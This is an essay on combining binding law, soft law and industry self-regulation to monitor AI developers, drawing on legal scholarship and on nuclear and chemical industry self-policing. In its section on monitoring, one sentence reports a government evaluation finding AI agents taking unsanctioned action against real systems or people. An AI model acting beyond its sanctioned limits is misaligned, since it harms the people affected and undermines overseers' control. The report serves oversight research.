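# Hard law, soft law and self-regulation as complementary tools for monitoring AI systems

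## The three kinds of rule and the ways they are joined

Governments, standards bodies and AI companies all write rules about how developers should build, test and monitor AI systems. Some are legally binding, some are only recommendations, and some are rules a company sets for itself. These kinds of rule seldom operate alone. A statute may require companies to follow a standard drafted by a private committee, or a regulator may hold a company to its own safety manual. How much an outsider can find out about an AI developer depends a good deal on how these rules are combined.

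*Hard law* means legally binding rules that a court or public authority can enforce. It includes legislation, regulations, executive orders, court decisions and local ordinances, according to ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest AI example. Among other things, it requires the makers of the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and track serious incidents. Violations of the Act can lead to fines.

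*Soft law* means standards, codes, guidelines and principles that set expectations but nobody can enforce directly by law. The AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, are a typical case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts 47 adherents to the principles, and an adherent that ignores them faces no penalty.

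Under *self-regulation*, a company or industry writes its own rules and checks its own compliance. Google's AI principles are an example. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, classes them as purely internal because Google published them to guide how its employees handle AI and to tell the public what to expect, not to influence anyone else.

Many scholars treat self-regulation as a form of soft law. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, does so in his Carnegie Council essay *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), though he adds that self-regulation is "far from the whole story". The distinction is useful for monitoring because under self-regulation a single company can write a rule, apply it and report on the results without any outsider seeing anything.

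### How much soft law there was by 2019

Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez searched for every AI soft-law programme published up to the end of 2019 and found 634, the earliest from 2001. About 90% of these date from 2017 to 2019, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. Public bodies created 36% of them, which surprised the two researchers, since people tend to think of soft law as industry's tool. In Europe, governments acting alone account for about half of the programmes and private companies for barely 1%, while in the United States each account for just under a quarter.

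Most of the 634 are statements of intent. Recommendations and strategies make up 54% and principles another 25%. Only 60 are standards, and 16 are certification or similar voluntary programmes.

About 30% of the programmes publicly mention any means of enforcement or implementation. That includes weak mechanisms, such as staff training, an internal committee or a budget line, as well as stronger ones, such as third-party verification. However, a programme that discloses no mechanism may still have one, and the search covered mainly English-language material. The count also stops before ChatGPT and before AI companies began publishing safety frameworks, in which developers name the dangers they test for and how they plan to respond, so it describes the "AI ethics" years and can't be used to estimate the present total. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a later dataset with more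 than 1,400 AI standards from four standards bodies alone.

### Why hardness is a matter of degree

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Snidal and colleagues, 2000) places rules on three separate scales, because a rule that no court can enforce may still be precise and closely supervised, and a binding rule may be too vague for anyone to tell who has broken it. The paper is about treaties, but its model of hard law comes from domestic statutes, and the scales also work well for rules outside treaties.

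*Obligation* is the degree to which a rule is legally binding. An unconditional duty ranks highest, followed by duties with escape clauses, then wording such as "endeavour to", and finally an express statement that the text creates no legal obligation.

*Precision* is how clearly the rule specifies the conduct it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "Do not drive recklessly", because drivers know the speed limit in advance, while a court has to decide afterwards whether someone's driving was reckless.

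*Delegation* is how much authority third parties have to interpret the rule, apply it and resolve disputes. It is highest when courts can make binding decisions, lower when mediators are involved, and lowest when the parties bargain among themselves.

Abbott and colleagues score their examples as simply high or low on each scale:

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
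| US statute capping emissions of a pollutant | High | High | High |
| Sherman Antitrust Act (US) | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Technical standards | Low | High | Low |

The Sherman Act's ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade" is vague, but it works as hard law because courts have spent more than a century giving it detail. Governments hardened the ozone regime over time, first accepting a binding but general convention and then adding exact rules in a second agreement two years later.

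The scales describe a rule without measuring its effects. Abbott and colleagues left effects out on purpose, because if compliance were part of the definition of hard law, no one could ask whether hard law improves compliance. A precise rule is also not necessarily a strict one. Drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour might slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. Abbott and colleagues did not claim that harder law is better.

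AI rules vary along the scales in much the same way. The AI Act's duties on the most capable models are binding, and a public authority enforces them. But a phrase like "state of the art" testing leaves a lot open to interpretation, so these duties fall near the Sherman Act on the scales. The code of practice that accompanies them is far more detailed and binds only the companies that sign it.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) shows that non-binding rules can be more precise than binding ones. The researchers coded each provision of 101 laws, guidelines and strategies from twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models (the most capable of their time). Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Of the 20 binding instruments, 15 never define general-purpose AI, the EU's legal term for models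 that can do many different tasks and go into many products, while nearly half of the non-binding instruments define it or something close to it. The difference is large, though the sample leaves out the United States and China and the researchers warn against generalising from it.

### The joints

Statutes typically create obligations that courts can enforce, but they lack the technical detail found in standards, which are not legally binding. *Co-regulation* is the general name for arrangements that combine the two, with the law setting the duty and industry helping to write or run the detailed rules. These arrangements differ in how much they leave to the company.

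The most direct way to join two kinds of rule is for a law to name a standard, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. This makes an optional standard compulsory without changing its text. Legislators also borrow wording and ideas without citing their source as authority. The AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, and Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces the Act's transparency and accountability requirements to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019.

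A *presumption of conformity* is a looser link between law and standards. The law states a duty in general terms, and anyone who follows a recognised standard is presumed to have met the duty it covers. The standard is optional, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show that its own approach meets the duty. Under the AI Act, the European Commission asks private European standards bodies to write such standards.

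Good sources differ on whether a code of practice earns the same presumption. Hadfield and Clark (2023) write in *Regulatory Markets* that until the standards exist, a company can show "presumptive compliance" by following an applicable code. Schwab and colleagues read the Act more narrowly. They say a company may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal give it the presumption, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. Their reading follows the articles they cite and is probably right. If so, a signatory has a good argument that it complies, but the regulator can still reject that argument.

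A *safe harbour* protects those who follow a named standard or procedure from liability or penalty. It favours the company more than a presumption does, since a presumption only decides who has to prove what. In the Carnegie Council podcast *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), Gutierrez lists protection against litigation among companies' selfish reasons for adopting soft law.

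Marchant points out that once an industry has settled on a set of principles, a court may hold a company liable for harm that came from ignoring them, and an insurer may refuse to cover it. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also names journals, research funders and government action against deceptive business practices as indirect enforcers. The last of these matters for self-regulation because a company that publicly promises a safeguard and does not provide it may have misled its customers.

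Under *enforced self-regulation*, the law requires a company to write its own rules and penalises it for breaking them. California's 2025 frontier AI law takes this approach to safety frameworks. Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, put almost all Western AI regulation in this category, including schemes that only encourage firms to assess their risks and plan for them. That stretches the term, since a plan that a company may drop without penalty is ordinary self-regulation. Even under enforced self-regulation, a company can comply easily by promising little, unless the law also says what the plan must contain or lets someone reject a poor one.

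Legislators can instead require companies to hire an outside auditor. In a *third-party audit*, an outside body examines whether a company or system meets stated criteria. New York City requires one for some automated hiring tools. The city does not need its own inspectors, but somebody has to decide what the auditor examines, who picks the auditor and who pays. Hadfield and Clark would go much further. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, and companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. The government would then audit the regulators against those outcomes.

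Finally, some voluntary rules exist because binding ones might follow. The video-game industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which labels games by age, to avoid labels required by Congress. Governments rely on the same threat when they issue guidelines. More than a dozen have done so for self-driving cars, and Marchant thinks carmakers have reason to comply because formal regulation would cost them more. This works only while the threat is believable. Scholars disagree about whether such rules prepare for binding law or help prevent it.

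### What monitoring a developer involves

Nearly all the useful information starts out with the developer, which holds the training records, test results, risk assessments and internal policies. Outsiders see these documents if the company publishes them or if a law compels it to hand them over, as the AI Act does for technical documentation that the authorities request. But fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped require anyone to share the result with a named authority.

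Documents contain only what somebody chose to write down. Testing a model produces new evidence, and outside testers can do it without relying on the company's word. A developer can test a model during training, before release and with its safeguards switched off, but an outsider without special permission can test only the finished product once it is released to the public. Government testers with better access have found problems. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates advanced models, reported nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

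Logs record what a model did, when and on whose instructions. The developer has the logs for its own services, but a business that runs the model on its own machines may have the only logs of that use. Staff know things that were never written down, such as which test the company cut short and why. Without access to the logs and the engineers, an inspector has little to check the company's paperwork against.

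An *incident report* is a notice to an authority or the public that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. The developer is often the first to know, but sometimes a customer is, or the organisation whose computers the system broke into. A reporting duty that falls only on the developer will miss incidents the developer has not noticed. The remaining source is whistleblowers, who matter most when the company is hiding something. A law can protect them and give them someone to tell, but it cannot make them come forward.

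### Four aims

Combining rules is worthwhile only if the combination achieves something that a single rule would not. Four aims make that possible to judge.

*Monitoring capacity* is the staff, skill, access and information that let someone find out what a developer and its systems do. Legal power is only part of it, since an agency may have the right to demand test results but employ nobody who can interpret them. Schwab and colleagues recorded the powers of each public body they mapped, but say they could not tell whether it had the people or the budget to use them.

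*Accountability* means that when something fails, an identifiable person or organisation has to explain the failure, put it right and, where the fault is serious, pay. Capacity does not guarantee accountability, since almost every model-evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions lacks the power to act on its own findings.

*Precaution* is acting against a serious possible harm before there is proof that it will occur. For AI this mostly means acting before release, while the developer can still change the model's abilities or withhold it. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on misuse can be enforced only after somebody misuses the model, so it scores poorly on precaution even if the penalty is firm.

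*Transparency* means that the public, and not just a regulator, can check what a developer says and does. It can conflict with the other aims. Confidential access to logs helps a regulator monitor developers but gives the public no new information. A published safety policy with no penalty attached lets everyone see when a developer breaks its promise, but gives nobody the power to punish it. Some information is also harmful to publish. A full account of how testers got weapons advice out of a model could help someone seeking a weapon. That is a fair reason to publish a summary and send the rest to an authority, but a company that would rather publish nothing can also use it as an excuse.

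## The case for combining them and the case against

Few people in this debate want only one kind of rule. Marchant accepts that some uses of AI need binding law, and his critics accept that legislators can't write every technical test. They disagree mostly about which kind should come first and whether early voluntary rules help or hinder any laws that follow.

### Soft law first

The usual argument for starting with soft law is that AI changes faster than any traditional regulator can write rules for it, which Marchant calls the "pacing problem". In the United States, an agency often needs more than a year to turn a proposed rule into a final one, according to John Villasenor's *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* (Brookings, 2020). Marchant uses nanotechnology as a warning, recalling in his Carnegie Council essay that some people in discussions around 2006 insisted that only hard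 law would be adequate. By 2021 the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

Soft law has advantages besides speed. AI cuts across industries and agencies, and no existing safety regulator is responsible for some of the concerns it raises, such as job losses. An agency can act only within its legal powers, while a standards body can take up any concern, work in several countries at once, and revise its approach later. Villasenor adds that no government could staff agencies to supervise every use of AI. He would keep regulation for uses like self-driving cars, where failures can kill and products take about as long to develop as laws do, and leave most other uses to soft law.

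Villasenor admits that standards can take years too. His answer is that engineers can update a standard more easily than a legislature can amend a statute, as they have done with Wi-Fi for decades. But Wi-Fi is a friendly example, because every manufacturer wants its devices to connect. Marchant concedes that guidelines work better when every company has a reason to follow them, and that it is much harder to get companies to accept ones that cut their profits, such as a rule against using AI to manipulate people. A safety test that delays a product launch also costs money, so Wi-Fi is a poor guide to whether companies would adopt it. (Microsoft, Google and IBM all give money to Brookings, which says that donations do not influence its findings.)

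In January 2019 Marchant expected no comprehensive regulation of AI "for some time", unless a disaster forced it. The European Union adopted the AI Act five years later without such a disaster. The delay supports his point about pace, but waiting for a law was not hopeless. China moved faster. Hadfield and Clark describe how its binding measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and its standards body then turned them into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. So binding rules can be quick and exact, at least in a one-party state that doesn't have to debate them. The effect of these tests on the quality and cost of the systems is still unknown.

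### Binding law first

Marchant himself raises the first objection to soft law, that the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not. This is a bigger problem for dangerous AI than for most products, because one careless developer could cause the harm that all the others worked to prevent. The careful companies also bear costs that the careless one avoids, which gives them a reason to become less careful.

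His answer is indirect enforcement. Stem cell researchers who want to publish in a top journal have to show that they followed agreed research standards, and some insurers required nanotechnology companies to manage their risks before covering them. These are good examples, but in both cases the journal or insurer controlled something the researcher or company needed. An AI developer doesn't need to publish in a journal, and a rich one may be able to do without insurance.

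Another worry is that voluntary rules delay binding ones. A company can publish principles and look responsible while changing very little, which critics call "ethics washing" and Marchant calls "whitewashing". In *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, a commentary from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, Wong argues that legislators also face pressure to step back and let companies decide, because few of them understand AI well and they depend on industry for expertise.

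Britain may be a case where faith in voluntary rules delayed legislation. In 2018 a House of Lords committee heard warnings about premature regulation and recommended an ethical code that could later form the basis of a statute if one proved necessary. Five years later the government still saw no need for an AI law. However, ministers who wanted to promote innovation might have waited anyway.

The hardest objection to answer concerns consent. Voters can remove legislators, but they can't remove the people who run a company or sit on a private standards committee. Hadfield and Clark call this the "democratic deficit" and use the example of steam boilers to explain when it matters. The Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for boilers in 1836, and no vote was needed because everyone agreed on the goal of preventing explosions. By contrast, the drafters of a standard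 on algorithmic bias have to choose between several statistical measures of fairness that no system can satisfy all at once, and citizens disagree about which one is right.

Defenders of soft law often answer that it is a first draft of binding law. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* (2023), say that a treaty on AI "would be preferable" but that governments should not wait for one, since they can build on voluntary arrangements later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also began without legal force. Wong warns that legislators who turn an industry's rules into law may also turn the corporate goals behind them into law. Both could be right, depending on who wrote the rules. Governments drafted and adopted the Universal Declaration, whereas a company writes the safety framework that is meant to restrain it.

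The law-first view also has a weakness, since a binding law may contain little detail. Canada's toy rules specify how far a flame may travel in seven seconds along the fabric of a doll held at 45 degrees. Hadfield and Clark find nothing comparable in Western AI law, which requires developers to assess and reduce risks without specifying how to measure a risk or how much is acceptable. They call this the "technical deficit".

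Governments can also put law first without writing one big AI statute. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) recommended enforcing existing discrimination and data protection law better, then considering extra rules sector by sector. This avoids some of the pacing problem because those laws already apply, but an AI system may still sort people into new groups that no discrimination statute protects, and treat some of those groups unfairly.

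### When soft law undermines hard law

Advocates of combining different kinds of rules usually assume that the rules support each other. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, say that this is only sometimes true in agreements between states, and they describe three relationships between hard and soft law.

Hard and soft law can be *alternatives*. States tend to choose a binding agreement when cheating would be costly, because binding promises are more believable and easier to monitor. They tend to choose a non-binding one when they are unsure what will work, or when they would never agree to anything enforceable. States sometimes promise more in a non-binding agreement because they don't have to worry about enforcement. Hard and soft law can also be *complements*, as when a voluntary text prepares the way for a treaty or fills in the details of an existing one. They can also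 be *antagonists*, as a government that dislikes an existing rule may promote a new one to weaken it.

Shaffer and Pollack's main example is the dispute over genetically modified food. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has binding rules that require countries to base food safety restrictions on a risk assessment. A separate biosafety treaty, which the EU supported and the United States never joined, encouraged countries that wanted to restrict modified crops. The United States brought a WTO complaint against the EU in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled against the EU, mostly for taking too long over approvals, but avoided the question of whether the crops were safe. Shaffer and Pollack think the panel was trying to avoid a conflict with the biosafety treaty, although they accept that nobody can know what influenced its members.

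As the binding rules became less clear, delegates to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes voluntary food standards, quarrelled more and found it harder to agree. They knew that the commission's standards could come up in WTO cases, so they often bargained over trade interests when they were supposed to be discussing science.

On this account, the relationship depends on whether powerful parties disagree about who gains and who loses. When the United States and the EU want the same thing, hard and soft law usually reinforce each other. Shaffer and Pollack suspect that earlier scholars so often found the two working together because they mostly studied such cases. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) later found soft law undermining binding rules on the use of force, where the stakes are even higher.

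Applying this to companies takes some care, but Shaffer and Pollack do say that non-state actors use soft law in the same way. A developer and a regulator would both benefit from a common format for incident reports, so a voluntary standard for those reports would probably help the law. Their interests differ on whether a failed safety test should stop a release, so the developer has a reason to promote a loose standard on that question and then argue that following it satisfies the law. The Codex example also suggests that once a standard has legal consequences, the experts who draft it will start to negotiate like lawyers.

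### Responsive regulation

The best-known argument for combining the three comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They think a regulator does badly if it always punishes or always persuades. In their view, it should cooperate with a company that cooperates, punish one that does not, and forgive one that changes its ways.

Their *enforcement pyramid* turns this into a series of steps. In one example, which would suit workplace safety or pollution, the agency begins with persuasion. If that fails, it goes on to:

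1. send a warning letter;
2. impose a civil fine;
3. bring a criminal prosecution;
4. close the plant or suspend the company's licence for a time;
5. revoke the licence permanently.

The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. It needs steps in the middle because a regulator whose only power is drastic can rarely use it. If a broadcasting agency can do nothing except take a station off the air, the public will not accept that penalty for an ordinary offence, and the station knows this. If the penalty at the top is too light for the worst offence, a bold company may find it profitable to break the rule. Rising penalties also discourage stalling, which is otherwise a sensible strategy for a company that expects to negotiate a better deal later.

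Ayres and Braithwaite then describe a second pyramid for a whole industry. The government first invites the industry to regulate itself. If companies abuse that freedom, it moves to enforced self-regulation, then to direct rules with punishment at an agency's discretion, and finally to direct rules with automatic punishment. This partly satisfies both sides of the argument above, because soft law is tried first and companies take it seriously, knowing that binding law can follow.

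The evidence in the book is suggestive at best. Braithwaite and his colleagues had classified 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced their rules, and one group fit the theory because it had enormous powers that it almost never used. The central bank, for example, could take over a commercial bank but relied on persuasion. However, the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals any better than the rest, and an agency might also leave its powers unused because it has grown too close to the industry it regulates. *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on Braithwaite's website, lists newer studies that he regards as evidence that the approach works.

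Gradual escalation has often been difficult in practice. Mascini (2013) suggests in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* that practitioners liked the pyramid partly because it endorsed the professional autonomy they wanted. He also thinks its popularity led scholars to neglect the wider questions in *Responsive Regulation* about how to regulate a capitalist economy.

Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted trade unions or public interest groups to take part in enforcement, to keep regulators from becoming too friendly with companies. Braithwaite still considers this essential, writing that without it regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power". For AI, it would mean letting an outside group see much of what the regulator sees, which developers would probably resist, citing security and trade secrets.

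Responsive regulation suits repeated, moderate violations better than a single catastrophe. If the first sign of failure is that a model has helped somebody make a weapon, a warning letter comes too late. Ayres and Braithwaite offer a partial answer, since their quiet but powerful agencies include drug regulators, which can keep a product off the market before it harms anyone. An AI regulator with a similar power over releases could still spend most of its time persuading, but it would need that power from the beginning, not just after self-regulation had failed.

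### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose licensed private regulators as a way to deal with the technical and democratic deficits together. They call the arrangement a *regulatory market*, and they work through the case of AI models that might help someone make a biological weapon:

1. The government sets a date by which every developer of frontier models must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
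2. An official expert group sets the standard for a licence. The testing company's methods must give high confidence that even the best available attacks could not make a model useful to a non-state group trying to produce listed toxins.
3. Testing companies apply, and the experts judge their methods.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed company and pays it.
5. The experts keep checking the testing companies' performance and add more exact requirements as they learn. A company that falls short can lose its licence.

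Because the government sets the required outcome, testing companies are meant to compete on cost and efficiency, not leniency. Officials would also have fewer organizations to oversee, perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies.

That advantage mostly disappears for frontier models, which only a handful of companies make. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators. A testing company with very few possible customers has a strong reason not to displease any of them. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting market share, making it easy to switch, and having rival testers help expose cheats.

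Hadfield and Clark also name two failures in systems that look like the one they propose. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were not liable for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate before the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Hadfield and Clark respond that governments must fund oversight properly and be willing to take licences away, but they admit that no regulatory design can create the political will to do this.

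Private regulators' results are also hard to measure for the gravest risks. A government can compare regulators by counting car accidents, but it can't count the biological attacks that a test prevented. Officials would therefore have to judge the testers' methods directly, which takes much of the expertise that the market was supposed to provide.

### A worked example

Combining hard law, soft law and self-regulation should make it more likely that somebody notices a company's breach and that the company loses more than it gained from the breach.

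Suppose a developer skips a required safety check. A government inspector has a 0.2 chance of discovering this, a paid auditor has a 0.3 chance and an outside researcher also has a 0.3 chance. If the three work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.39. The chance that at least one catches it is therefore:

1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.61

Three rather weak checks have produced a fairly good one, which is the best argument for having several.

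If all three rely on the company's own log, and the company records such events only 40% of the time, the overall chance of finding an event falls to 0.4 × 0.61, or about 0.24, because nobody finds an event that wasn't recorded. The auditor alone had a better chance when it did not need the log. Adding more people to read the log could never raise the chance above 0.4. If the company recorded 80% of events, the chance would double to about 0.49, so a binding duty to keep records, or access that doesn't depend on them, may help more than another auditor.

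Next, suppose that skipping the check saves the company $50 million. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. One possible fine is $1 million, and another is 3% of a $50 billion turnover, which comes to $1.5 billion. (California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act have ceilings of roughly these two kinds.)

| Fine | Expected penalty at 0.61 | Expected penalty at 0.24 | Gain from skipping the check |
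|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.61 million | $0.24 million | $50 million |
| $1.5 billion | $915 million | $360 million | $50 million |

With the small fine, better monitoring makes almost no difference, because the company would still come out $49 million ahead even if the authorities caught every breach. Ayres and Braithwaite warn about this gap at the top of the pyramid. With the large fine, the company can expect to lose money by skipping the check at either level of detection, and this remains true until the chance of being caught drops to about 3%. To wipe out the gain, the fine would have to exceed about $82 million if the chance of being caught is 0.61, and about $208 million if it is 0.24.

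The model leaves out factors that could strengthen or weaken deterrence. A company that is caught may also lose customers, staff and investors, and people it harmed may sue, so even a $1 million fine could be the smallest part of its losses. Ayres and Braithwaite particularly emphasize bad publicity. But discovery doesn't guarantee punishment, since a regulator may lose in court, settle for less or never ask for the maximum. Managers may also care more about this year's launch than about a fine that arrives after they have left. An expected penalty that fails to deter has no value as a precaution against irreversible harm.

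The model also treats the 40% recording rate as fixed, although the size of the fine could change it. A company that faces a $1.5 billion penalty for what is in its log has a strong reason to record little. One remedy is to punish missing records heavily and go easier on companies that report their own failures. Ayres and Braithwaite's account of informers suggests why both are necessary. People come forward partly because they expect gentler treatment than those who stay silent, which they have no reason to expect from an agency that never punishes anyone.

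## Industry self-policing in nuclear power and chemicals

In the United States, nuclear power companies and chemical manufacturers each began to police themselves after a disaster turned the public against their industry. The nuclear companies founded an institute that inspects their plants, grades them and can call in a federal regulator. The chemical companies wrote a code and reported on their own compliance. Scholars mostly regard the nuclear scheme as a success, but the best-known study of the chemical scheme found no evidence that it reduced its members' pollution.

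### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania set off a backlash against every American nuclear operator, including the well-run ones. The operators realised that one careless company could ruin them all, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and gave it a good deal of power over themselves. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes this response, drawing on well over a hundred interviews.

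The companies help to write INPO's performance objectives and then commit to meeting them, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO sends a team, including experts on loan from other operators, into each plant. The team looks for excellence, not just compliance with the law, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO then briefs the company's chief executive with the plant's managers present, which makes it hard for bad news to go unreported.

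Each plant also gets a numerical grade. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says that the chief executives meet privately once a year and see the plants ranked from best to worst. Executives seem to take this seriously. One told Claims Journal (2010), "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

Poor inspection results can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers, sells policies only to INPO members and considers INPO's inspections when it sets premiums (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*).

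If all this fails, INPO can go to the NRC, which has the power to revoke a plant's licence. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that by the late 1990s INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a member. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Trout, citing Rees, adds that INPO got two top executives at one plant owner fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. INPO rarely needs to involve the NRC, much like the quiet but powerful agencies in Ayres and Braithwaite's account of responsive regulation.

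It is hard to establish how much safer INPO has made nuclear power. Rees had no similar industry without INPO to use as a comparison, and regulators also became stricter after the Three Mile Island accident. The United States has not had another reactor accident like it, but such accidents are so rare that their absence for a few decades is weak evidence of INPO's effect. Many descriptions of INPO also come from people who ran it or belonged to it.

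The public can't check INPO's grades because they are confidential. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, counts confidentiality among the reasons it works, and he may be right, since plant staff probably talk more freely when their words won't be published. The arrangement lets insiders monitor plants closely and hold them accountable, but it offers everyone else very little transparency.

A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing details about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement to avoid more bad publicity, and the case ended abruptly.

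### Chemicals after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and in polls most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

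Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes covering matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes contained more than a hundred management practices but set no targets for results. For example, one code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

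Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody from outside had to verify it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the study. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This restraint came partly from timidity and partly from antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may go in punishing each other.

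Economists would expect two problems with such a scheme. Dirty companies may join to improve their image (*adverse selection*), and companies may do less after joining because nobody is checking (*moral hazard*). Other scholars thought that shame, new norms and shared know-how could make up for the lack of penalties. King and Lenox tested which view was right.

### How King and Lenox tested Responsible Care

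King and Lenox could study Responsible Care because American law already required factories to report their toxic emissions to a public database, the Toxic Release Inventory. They used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical facilities, which belonged to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participants were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

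Adding up pounds of emissions would have been misleading, since some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox therefore weighted each one by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit, separately for each year and each narrow branch of the industry:

expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

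A facility's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, put on a standard scale, so a positive score meant it was dirtier than similar facilities. Its improvement was the fall in that score from one year to the next. To score a firm, King and Lenox averaged its facilities' scores, giving more weight to bigger facilities.

Firms that were dirtier, larger or better known were more likely to be members in 1990. After that, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 points a year when King and Lenox compared firms and 0.021 points a year when they compared facilities. Both differences were statistically significant but small. The firm-level difference was about a ninth of the typical variation in a firm's yearly improvement.

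A stricter test compares each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between firms. The estimates were still negative, at −0.070 points for firms and −0.009 for facilities, but neither was statistically significant. This test relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, of which there were few. The safest reading is that Responsible Care did not noticeably speed up its members' improvement. The evidence that it slowed them down is weaker.

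The industry's overall toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the yearly improvement of companies outside Responsible Care rose by about 11 percentage points, while that of members rose by about 2. A member could have published a chart of its falling emissions and credited the program. Only a comparison with non-members would have shown that members' improvement had sped up less.

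The study could be unfair to the programme. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Members were also supposed to help their suppliers and customers improve, so some of the benefit may have gone to non-members. The codes covered more than emissions, including worker accidents, which King and Lenox did not measure. Their models also explained only a small part of why some companies improved more than others.

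By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. If so, two outside academics using public data helped bring about improvements that the association's own reporting had not.

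### What inspection and threats change

King and Lenox suspected that INPO worked because "informed outsiders" could punish its members. But nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition than chemicals, and two cases can't show which of these differences mattered.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked more directly at the role of the regulator. They followed a sample of American industrial facilities from 1993 to 2003, all subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Some of these facilities had formally committed to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel asked under what conditions this commitment led to better compliance practices and results, rather than being only symbolic.

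They found that facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

The first two results are compatible because inspections and threats affect companies differently. Frequent inspection makes it harder to get away with an empty promise, and if competitors are inspected too, an honest company is less likely to lose business to one that cheats. A direct threat gives a company a reason to promise something quickly, whether or not it intends to change. Short and Toffel think threats can also weaken a company's own sense that it ought to comply.

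Short and Toffel's study was observational, so the results might partly reflect which companies made the promises. Companies that volunteered without pressure were probably more willing to comply to begin with, and regulators don't choose whom to inspect at random. Even so, the result for poor compliers fits with King and Lenox's finding that dirtier firms joined Responsible Care. The companies that most need monitoring may make the least reliable promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

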